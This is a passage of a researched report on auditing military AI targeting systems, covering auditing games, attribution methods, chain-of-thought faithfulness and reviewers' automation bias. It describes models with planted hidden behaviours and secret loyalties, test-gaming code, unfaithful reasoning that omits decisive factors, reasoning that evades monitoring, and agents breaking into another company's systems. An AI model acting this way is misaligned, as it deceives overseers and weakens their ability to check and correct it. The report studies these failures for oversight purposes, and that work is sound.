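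With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, so it needed control only over the format of the input. Tools that read or altered the target model's internals did worse. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

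These results seem to contradict those of the lie-detection task, in which access to a single hidden layer helped more than anything else. The results probably differ because Goyal and colleagues trained their probe on labelled lies, whereas the *AuditBench* agent had to form its own hypothesis from whatever the tools produced. In one case, the planted behaviour was to write code that returned the expected test answers without solving the problem. A white-box tool picked out features about the input and output formats of programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. White-box access helped in other cases. One tool pointed the agent towards the right subject, raising its detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 attempt in 16 to 8 in 16.

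Later work reports higher success rates, but the improvement is smaller than its own comparison suggests. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on across hundreds of models with known behaviours, so that a related model would describe its own behaviour when asked. The agent succeeded 59 per cent of the time with this add-on and 53 per cent with the next-best tool they compared, but Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58 per cent for their best tool. On a replica of the 2025 model, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 behaviours, including one the model had picked up without direct training, but never the objective that connected them.

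*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of about 83 to 91 per cent for a tool that adjusts a model's internal numerical values to encourage honesty. The test covered only models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, which are the easiest to audit. The best outside method in *AuditBench* had already reached 83 to 87 per cent on models of this kind.

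### Four methods applied to a targeting system

Suppose a system ranks people using telephone and travel records, and an inspector suspects that living in a certain district counts against them. The inspector could try each of the main methods from these experiments, but the army would have to provide very different kinds of access for each.

The most direct test uses paired inputs. The inspector changes only the district in a record and compares the two scores. Scores are much better than yes/no answers here because they show a district effect even for people far below the threshold. The inspector would need a test copy of the system that accepts invented records without putting anyone on an operational list.

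The inspector would also need to know how raw intelligence becomes a record. If the software infers where a person lives from phone masts and journeys, no single field contains the district, so changing it means constructing a plausible month of movements for that person. For a system that reads drone video, someone would have to edit the footage to change a vehicle's colour or cargo.

Realistic test material is hard to produce without the owner's help. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how often an automated auditor's test conversations could pass for real use of a coding model. They could 4.6 per cent of the time when the auditor invented everything, and 32.8 per cent of the time when it had the real instructions, tool definitions and code. The extra realism did not significantly change how often the model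 misbehaved. This suggests that unrealistic tests are not always misleading, though that may not hold for a targeting model.

If the inspector doesn't know which feature to suspect, the inspector can look for one with a surrogate model. This is a simple model, such as a points table or a short decision tree, fitted to many records and the system's outputs for them. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of new records on which it agrees with the original system. If fidelity is high, the inspector treats the surrogate as a description of the system's whole rule. A feature attribution explains only one score at a time.

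Fidelity can mislead when a system selects few people. The system in the earlier worked example selected 25,800 of 1,000,000 people. A surrogate with 99 per cent fidelity disagrees with it on 10,000 people. If all of them were among the 25,800, the surrogate would miss 39 per cent of the selections. The inspector should measure agreement separately for selected people, and especially for those near the threshold. Even perfect agreement would not show whether the system uses district or something correlated with it, since many rules can produce the same answers.

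To fit a surrogate, the inspector needs thousands of real input records, with outputs for both the people the system selected and those it didn't. A list of past targets is no use on its own. A simple surrogate also needs features that a person can name, which are easy to find in phone records and hard to find in images. The army can reasonably object to releasing the surrogate, because an enemy could learn from a faithful one which behaviour to avoid. The surrogate would probably have to be as secret as the system it describes.

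A probe requires access to the model itself. To find out whether the system has in effect inferred people's ethnicity, the inspector runs it on records of people whose ethnicity is known, saves the values in one hidden layer, and trains a small classifier to predict ethnicity from them. Success on new records shows that the model contains this information but not that it uses it, because a model that takes district as an input will carry some information about ethnicity whether or not its score depends on that information. To test whether it does, the inspector has to alter the part of the internal values that encodes ethnicity and see whether the selections change.

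This takes white-box access, a cleared computer that can run the model, and records labelled by ethnicity, which an agency may not hold or may not be allowed to use. The inspector also has to run the model in person, because the owner could otherwise supply internal values from a different model. An army might offer access to a single hidden layer as a compromise. The lie-detection results suggest that one layer near the output could be enough. In the manipulation task, however, the layer nearest the input added information that the others lacked, and in a targeting system that layer is closest to the raw intelligence.

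Probes also need testing on kinds of problem they were not trained to find. A probe trained on a known case of ethnic bias may well miss bias against a different group, just as the lie detectors missed new kinds of lie. If the system is a points table, it has no hidden layers to probe, but the inspector can read the weights directly.

Searching the training data is a form of outside-the-box access and may not involve running the model. The inspector obtains the labelled examples, along with records of who labelled them, when and from what source. The inspector then searches the examples for the suspected criterion, counts how often each feature occurs with each label, and reads a random sample in full. If 70 per cent of the people labelled as members come from a district with 20 per cent of the population, the model could have learned to use district as a criterion. Paired inputs can then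 show whether it did. Searching the data also reveals problems that output tests would not explain, such as an instruction to analysts to label cooks and pay clerks as fighters.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports experiments on models with a planted loyalty to one politician. Black-box tests failed to detect the loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician to look for, but a search of the training data found the examples used to plant it.

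In a targeting system, the relevant files may belong to several intelligence services, some of them foreign, whose rules forbid sharing them. The supplier may also have started from a general model whose training data the army has never seen. An inspector would need the army to have kept the data exactly as it was when the model was trained, because later corrections would hide what the model learned from.

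### Planted properties and disputed labels

How well these experiments apply to targeting depends on how securely anyone knows the right answer, and even in the laboratory the answer can be uncertain. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who found nothing in one of the other six might have been right.

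In targeting data, the labels themselves are disputed. Two analysts can read the same file and disagree on whether a man who drives for an armed group is a member of it, and no builder knows the correct answer. Suppose an auditor tests a detector that separates members from non-members perfectly, using equal numbers of people labelled as each. If 10 per cent of the labels in each group are wrong, the perfect detector's AUROC is 0.90, while a detector that has learned to copy the analysts' mistakes scores 1. The test would then favour the worse detector, and adding more records with the same errors would not help.

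Researchers who plant a behaviour often train the model on documents that describe it or conversations that display it, so a search of the training data can find a passage that reveals it. But an intelligence database is unlikely to contain an instruction to select people from one district. The bias would lie in which people the analysts chose to investigate, and it would show up only as a pattern across thousands of individually reasonable files.

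The rules of some games make auditing look easier than it would be in practice. An *AuditBench* agent is told that its model has a hidden behaviour, and it loses no points if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. A military inspector who made ten allegations, nine of them false, would not be trusted with another inspection. Auditors lost the game run by Taylor and colleagues, which included models without hidden behaviour and penalised false accusations.

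Other differences make the inspector's job easier. The builders of these language models trained them to resist discovery, while an army that has picked up a bad proxy by accident is not hiding it. A system that scores people on 30 named features is also far simpler than a language model with 70 billion parameters, and checking whether district matters is easier than searching for any possible fault. For such a system, the fairness and paired-input results are probably a better guide than the auditing games, which are more relevant to the language models that Maven now includes. Sheshadri and colleagues point out, though, that behaviours planted by brief additional training may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually.

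All of this evidence comes from experiments that gave auditors access they may not get in practice. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies, each requiring deeper access than the last. They place the best current practice at the first level and consider the third and fourth not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level.

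An auditor may get little access even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. The researchers and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions beforehand, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers could not query the main model involved, though even the losing team in the 2025 game had been able to query the model it studied.

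## Whether a system's explanations reveal its criteria

An army that denies an inspector the access used in those experiments may still cite the explanations its software displays. Software that scores records or images can show a feature attribution, which divides a single score among the features behind it. A language model that sifts intelligence or ranks targets can generate a written explanation of its output. An officer could easily take either for the system's actual criteria, so it matters how closely each matches what the system does.

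### Dividing a score among its features

Many attribution tools estimate Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. Suppose a system scores people on two features, contact with a known militant and residence in a particular district, and selects anyone with 50 points or more.

| Contact | Lives in district | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 |
| Yes | No | 40 |
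| No | Yes | 20 |
| Yes | Yes | 80 |

A man with both features scores 80, which is 70 more than a person with neither. The 70 points can be divided between the features by starting with neither feature and adding one at a time. If contact comes first, it adds 30 points and district adds the other 40. If district comes first, it adds 10 and contact adds 60. A feature's Shapley value is the average number of points it adds over the possible orders, so contact gets (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 and district gets (40 + 10) / 2 = 25.

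A man whose explanation reads "contact 45, district 25" would score 40 if he lived elsewhere, and the system would not select him. An officer who reads that explanation might still conclude that the district was a minor factor.

A second system might start at 10 and always add 45 for contact and 25 for district. It would give this man the same score and the same attribution. It would also select a person with contact who lives elsewhere, at 55 points, whom the first system would not select. The second system in effect selects on contact, while the first requires both contact and the district. The explanation of this man's case fits both rules, even with only two features and exact arithmetic.

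The values also depend on the baseline, meaning the record the software compares with the man's. If the baseline is a district resident without contact, who scores 20, contact gets all 60 points of the difference and district gets none, because the district is the same in both records. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), which used simulations to test whether attributions match true relevance, warns that a relevant feature can look irrelevant under a different baseline.

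The software also needs a rule for leaving a feature out of the calculation. Suppose a system ignores district and gives 80 points to people with contact and 10 to people without it. Half the population has contact and lives in the district, and the other half has no contact and lives elsewhere. One method changes the district while holding contact fixed, finds that the score stays the same, and gives district no credit. Another method uses the average score of everyone who shares the features known so far. For someone with contact who lives in the district, that average rises from 45 to 80 once either feature is known. The method splits the 35-point increase equally between the two features, so district gets 17.5 points even though the system ignores it.

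To find out which features the model uses, an inspector needs the method that changes one feature and holds the others fixed. The averaging method shows which features correlate with a high score, which may help find proxies but is easy to misread.

A real system usually has too many combinations of features to evaluate them all, so the software estimates the values from a sample, which adds error.

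### When attribution methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied six popular attribution methods to the same predictions. One of the models was a neural network that used seven features, including age, race and number of prior offences, to predict whether COMPAS, the American reoffending tool, would rate a defendant as high risk. The researchers compared the methods by rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the features in the same order of importance and −1 when the orders are opposite. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 10 had negative correlations for multiple defendants.

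Disagreement tended to be worse on a credit dataset with 20 features, and at least as bad for neural networks as for a simpler type of model. In a test on news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank and direction of fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. Those results are discouraging for a targeting system that draws on hundreds of features. They don't show which method was right, though, and two methods that agree can both be wrong.

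Some of the disagreement is to be expected because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, many of these methods calculate different quantities. Before a difference is treated as a real conflict, the paper recommends checking that the two methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and leave features out in the same way, and then measuring their sampling error. It also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can satisfy all of a short list of intuitively desirable properties. An inspector should therefore ask for the method and its settings along with the chart.

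A more direct check is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest, retrain the model and see how much its performance drops. This requires the training data. The result can also mislead when features are correlated, because the retrained model may use phone masts or travel times in place of a district feature that was removed.

For images, the explanation is usually a heat map that colours the areas that most affected the result. Krishna and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between two methods that divided images into segments, but only 0.001 between two that scored individual pixels.

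Even an accurate heat map shows where the model found its evidence but not how the model interpreted it. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) repeats an example from computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who showed two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog. One marked the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky, the other marked the evidence that it was a flute, and the two looked almost the same. A heat map of a lorry might confirm that the model relied on the tubes in the back, but an officer would still not know whether they were rockets or drainpipes.

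Explanations of this kind can also be made to mislead on purpose, so an inspector cannot simply trust those that the system's owner supplies.

### Reasons written by a language model

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it includes the factors that changed the answer. They usually test for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions that the model used it.

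In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a model as influenced by the hint if it switched to that answer. A separate language model then judged whether the written reasoning relied on the hint. Young compared its verdicts with those of a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and then sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

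| Hint | Answers influenced | Acknowledged, by the main judge | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag contains the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

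The main judge found that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of the influenced cases overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

These rates depend heavily on the test. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young found a rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possibly an update to the model. The definition matters a lot for the professor hint, presumably because a model can mention the professor without presenting the professor's view as its reason. Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, since almost any added text can change an answer. That would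 make the reasoning look less faithful than it is, especially for the hint about an earlier conversation, which influenced the fewest answers.

The officer's screen may reveal even less, because many products show only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for mentions of the hint in 10,506 cases where it had influenced the answer. Both the reasoning and the final answer mentioned it in 32.4 per cent of these cases, and only the reasoning did in 55.4 per cent. An officer reading only the answers would have seen no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. An inspector should therefore ask the army to keep the full reasoning, even if the operator's screen doesn't display it.

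*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks closer to target selection than a quiz with a planted hint. Seven models decided whom to interview for a job, whose loan to approve and whom to admit to university. The researchers made two versions of each file that differed in one attribute, such as a name or a sentence about religion. They reported an attribute if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions but the model gave it as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

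Every model had at least one unstated factor of this kind. The shifts ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one and acceptable in the other. A loan officer who read either explanation alone would have seen a plausible financial reason and no sign of a problem.

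The method tests only attributes that another language model generated, so it can miss others. The edits can also change more than the researchers intended, which led them to discard 42 per cent of the candidate attributes. When they deliberately gave one model secret biases, the method found 85 per cent of them. The method also counts an attribute as disclosed when a model mentions it only to deny that it mattered. In the loan task, Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds and dismissed them as irrelevant, which would mislead a reader if those backgrounds had affected the decision.

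Models that sift intelligence also have to judge sources, and reasoning in writing may not help them much with this. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave four models sources that contained either valid or impossible statistics. The models trusted both about equally, whether or not they reasoned in writing first. Their trust depended instead on whether a source sounded methodical. If an intelligence model wrote that it relied on a report because the report's method was sound, it might only be responding to how methodical the report sounded.

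### What developers said in 2026

AI companies use written reasoning to catch models that misbehave, which is easier than establishing every factor in a decision. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that incomplete reasoning can still be useful for monitoring because signs of misconduct often appear in it. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

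A year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and less likely to contain incriminating information. The evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, and the company considers Astra better behaved overall. OpenAI still describes preserving this kind of monitoring as a core research goal, but says auditors also need methods that examine more than the written reasoning. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026), an outside review of Anthropic's safety report on that model, similarly points out that monitors miss any reasoning that never appears in the text.

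New model designs could make a system's reasoning harder to read. OpenAI's Astra uses a looped Transformer, an architecture that can repeat some of its internal processing before it writes anything. The experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. An army that accepts a language model today because its reasoning is readable could lose that safeguard when the supplier replaces the model.

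### Whether commanders need explanations

Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute article that commanders cannot apply the law of war to a recommendation without knowing what it is based on. Before attacking a civilian for taking a direct part in hostilities, a commander must honestly determine from the available facts that the civilian is doing so. International law does not define direct participation, according to a US Navy handbook. The commander must also weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and that advantage changes as the campaign does. Sullivan doubts that anyone can verify a target without knowing what information led to the recommendation and how the system weighed it.

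His argument is most convincing when the target is a person whose status the software has inferred. An analyst who can see that the recommendation rests on a series of phone calls can check who was holding the phone, but one who sees only a score of 80 has to start the investigation again or take the score on trust.

Wood thinks soldiers need to predict what a system will do far more than they need explanations of it. Many autonomous weapons follow simple parameters, such as a radar signature or an aircraft's speed and heading, so their behaviour isn't mysterious. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation. If someone is supervising it, a short explanation may leave out the cause of a mistake, and a complete one takes too long to read in combat. Wood compares opaque AI to a combat dog. The handler cannot read the dog's mind, but after long training together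 can predict its behaviour better than an animal psychologist could.

Wood also fears that armies will treat explainability as a formality and cut back on training. He cites the American cruiser *USS Vincennes*, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. He attributes the disaster to overconfidence in the system, a poor interface and bad coordination, none of which an explainable system would necessarily have fixed. But he thinks explanations are valuable to engineers who design systems or investigate their faults.

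The experiments on attribution and written reasoning support Wood's distrust of short explanations. But his dog handler learns by seeing what the dog does and whether it was right, while the operator of a system that nominates people may never find out whether someone who was killed was a militant. Such an operator could become very good at predicting whom the system will select without learning whether it should select them. Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith and set their systems to keep false positives low, which is part of what an auditor is supposed to check.

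His later work narrows the disagreement. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another, and they treat target nomination separately. They worry that using AI to nominate targets lets people hand over the decision about who lives or dies, and that the way a system presents its recommendations can lead people to accept them too readily.

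Whether the officer needs an explanation probably depends on what other evidence is available. If the software flags a rocket launcher that is clearly visible in a current image, the officer can verify the target without knowing how the model found it. If the software classifies a person as a militant from phone and travel records, the officer has no comparable image to check. The officer then needs the records and enough time to assess them, and an explanation is useful mainly for showing which records to open first.

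### What an explanation can establish

An attribution for a single case can prove that a system uses a prohibited feature, such as district. If the calculation is exact and the software changed only the district, any value other than zero means that the district can affect the score. A value of zero does not prove that the district has no effect, since the baseline may have the same district or positive and negative effects may cancel out. Written reasons are weaker evidence. If a model writes that it counted a man's religion against him, the inspector has a good lead but still has to confirm it by changing the religion in the record and running the system again.

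A collection of explanations is a poor guide to the criteria as a whole. Operators normally see explanations only for the people the system selected, so the collection has the same gaps as any other sample of selected cases. Averaging the explanations over many cases can also hide a feature that raises some scores and lowers others.

Unfaithful reasoning makes rare criteria particularly hard to find. Suppose religion decides 1 selection in 1,000 and the model's explanations mention it in 12.4 per cent of those cases, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 in the loan task. An inspector would have to read about 24,000 explanations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing religion mentioned at least once. With a test copy of the system, the inspector could get the same chance of detecting the criterion by running about 3,000 pairs of records that differed only in religion, without relying on the model's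 explanations.

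## Whether human reviewers catch wrong recommendations

Officers who cannot rely on the software's explanations can still check its recommendations against other evidence, and governments often answer questions about targeting software by saying that someone does this. According to Wolf, Israel has responded to press reports by arguing that its forces verify targets the same way they would without AI. Israel is in effect claiming that people catch the software's mistakes. Researchers can test that claim by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

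### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer could try to check whether a single recommendation is right, how often the system is wrong, or which criteria it applies. Approving or rejecting targets one at a time directly checks only the first.

A reviewer needs evidence from outside the system to check a single case. According to Military Times, a congressional hearing in September 2026 opened with an example from Iraq. In 2004 Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. A system that selected people for firing weapons near a patrol would have selected both. Ellison made eye contact with one, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were a bridegroom's brothers, firing in celebration.

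Reviewers can also estimate the system's precision, though not how many members it missed, if their reviews are accurate and somebody keeps count.

A reviewer can judge every case correctly and still learn little about the system's criteria. Suppose half of an armed group lives in one district and half in another, and the system recommends 1,000 people, all genuine members from the first district. A reviewer who investigates each one thoroughly will approve all 1,000. The written criterion is membership, but the system in effect also requires residence in that district, and the civilians who live there bear all the incidental harm from the strikes. No single file would show this, and the reviewer becomes involved after other people have chosen the features the system uses.

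An inspector can learn more from rejections if reviewers record their reasons. If 60 of 100 people wrongly selected had fled the fighting and changed phones, the inspector would have good reason to suspect the system treats a change of phone as a sign of membership, and could test this with paired inputs.

### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described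 the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. People who had done well during practice switched less often.

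These figures are not error rates, because switching was the right choice whenever the first answer was wrong. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so had good reason to want help.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a later experiment that did count errors. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. The study compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the other group. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3,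 do not overlap.

Both rates include rounds in which the wrong advice repeated the participant's own mistake and so could not mislead them. The more important rate for a reviewer is how often wrong advice overturns a correct answer. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds (77 per cent for cadets, 52 per cent for the public), this happened about 11 per cent of the time for cadets and 35 per cent for the public. The true figures may be higher, since those rounds had no time limit.

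Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds analysed. They describe these as rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant and there was nothing to reject. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in 44 per cent of all rounds, which would give about 519 easier rounds with AI advice, and the analysis contains 516.

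Training may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment cannot prove it, because the cadets were also more accurate to begin with, knew more about AI and took part three years after the public did. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but they had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the description was no guide to its quality. Officers who trust a system because it has been tested depend on the quality of that test.

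### Kill decisions after random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants could no longer see the evidence when they received advice. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with either an enemy or a civilian symbol. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. A robot gave a randomly chosen answer, which disagreed with theirs half the time. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them that it could be wrong.

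| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in person | 423, online |
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision on whether to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's humanlike appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants reversed 67.9 per cent of the identifications that a talking humanoid disputed and 65.1 per cent of those that a plain machine disputed through a text box, an interface closer to military software. Participants who thought the robot more intelligent deferred to it more often. Participants received no feedback, so they could not find out that the robot's advice was worthless.

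Participants in the aircraft experiments could compare what they saw with a guide, whereas Holbrook's had only their memory of a briefly shown image. This may be why Holbrook's participants deferred more often, although the studies differ in many other ways. Reviewers who see only a score and a summary are more like Holbrook's participants, because they have little information of their own to check the recommendation against.

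### How a targeting cell differs

Unlike these participants, professional analysts have experience, colleagues, files and usually more than ten seconds. They also know that a mistake can kill someone, whereas the cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of their course marks for taking part. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures.

Other differences probably make errors harder to catch in a real cell. Analysts may work for weeks under pressure with software that is usually right, while the advice in these experiments was right about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Neither team tested what people do when the software fails to raise an alert, such as one about a clinic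 beside the target.

People's own accounts of their trust in machines are more reassuring, though people may not notice when they defer to one. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants often questioned whether a machine could understand morality, and none of those with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. People may also resist a machine's moral advice but accept its identification of a vehicle.

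### Twelve minutes per recommendation

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 20 reviewers work 10-hour shifts. They have 20 × 10 × 60 = 12,000 minutes in total, or 12 minutes per recommendation if they do nothing else. If two reviewers must check each recommendation and a quarter of each shift is spent on briefings, meals and paperwork, each reviewer has 4.5 minutes per recommendation. That is far longer than the 20 seconds reported in the press for checks of Lavender's output. However, Kahn and colleagues think accounts of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

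A staff of 20 is realistic. Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the Iraq war, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. The 1,000 targets reported for the first day of the war against Iran imply at least that many approvals, though officers may have prepared many of the targets long before.

In 12 minutes a reviewer can read a summary, look at a recent image and consult the no-strike list. Independently confirming that a person is a militant takes longer, because the reviewer has to establish who carries the phone, find a source the software did not use and check who else is in the building, which may mean waiting for a drone. The times below are illustrative.

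| Time per case | Cases 20 reviewers can finish in a day | Reviewers needed for 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 1,000 | 20 |
| 1 hour | 200 | 100 |
| 4 hours | 50 | 400 |

Reviewers can spend less time on easy cases and more on hard ones. If 800 recommendations are for objects such as rocket launchers, clearly visible in current images, and each takes two minutes, 52 minutes remain for each of the other 200. But someone other than the system has to decide which cases are easy. If reviewers skim the recommendations with the highest confidence scores, they will give the least attention to the mistakes with the highest scores.

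*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), combines a report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel with the ICRC's own observations. It cites estimates that software could cut some target analysis from hours to minutes, and some from minutes to seconds. It warns that when one system merges several analyses into a single output, even a reviewer who wants to examine the result may only be able to approve or reject it. The ICRC wants reviewers to have time to deliberate and a separate source to check against. It doubts that relying on one system's output alone would satisfy the legal duty to assess all available information.

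### Layered review, training and seeded cases

When analysts, lawyers and commanders all examine a target, no single reviewer has to catch every mistake, but they may all miss the same ones if they share a source. If 100 recommendations are wrong and three reviewers each independently catch 70 per cent of the mistakes, only about three get through. But if 20 of the 100 mistakes come from an outdated database that all three consult, those 20 pass every check, and about 22 get through in total. Adding an analyst with a different source therefore helps much more than adding a lawyer who reads the same file.

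Training is the other common proposal, and the cadets' results offer some support for it. But a short introduction to AI may not be enough. In the earlier survey, people with a little knowledge of AI switched more often than people with none, though this is only a correlation. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making reviewers deliberate before they see the machine's advice, which reduced overtrust in an earlier study of meal planning. However, their own participants committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still deferred to the robot.

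An army's approval rate cannot show whether its reviewers catch wrong recommendations. If they approve 98 per cent of 1,000 recommendations, they reject 20. Those 20 could include every mistake if only 20 recommendations were wrong, but no more than a fifth of the mistakes if 100 were wrong.

Supervisors can separate these possibilities by seeding the queue with recommendations they know to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags. If reviewers reject 40 of 50 seeded cases, their catch rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 67 to 89 per cent. If they also rightly reject 80 real recommendations, then about 100 real recommendations were probably wrong, and the reviewers missed about 20 of them. An army could publish these numbers without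 identifying any targets.

The estimate is reliable only if the seeds are as hard to spot as real mistakes and reviewers cannot tell them from real cases. The software must also stop an approved seed from reaching a weapon. Supervisors can seed only mistakes they recognise as mistakes. If they regard pay clerks as fighters, they will not insert a pay clerk as a seed, and reviewers who share that view could score 100 per cent while approving every clerk the system selects.

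### Testimony to Congress

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's September hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times. She said that the person who approves a strike often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation, and that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Her account agrees with the experiments and the time budget, but the report of her testimony includes no figures for how often reviewers miss a mistake.

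Mysyshyn also pointed out that if people build a system on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target, the AI will not correct that assumption. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards, and called for specialised training for targeting and intelligence staff.

Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that AI can help people verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. But he asked whether the Pentagon was collecting data on the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, and urged it to review operations for errors by AI-assisted systems. Liang reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that a defence bill approved by a Senate committee in June emphasises human judgment. Without data on the strikes'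 accuracy, however, Congress could not tell how well that judgment works.

The Pentagon has become less able to collect the data. In May its inspector general found that funding had ended for a platform to manage data on civilian harm, that the programme had lost staff, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI played a part in each incident, which the law does not require.

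## Military testing and legal review before use

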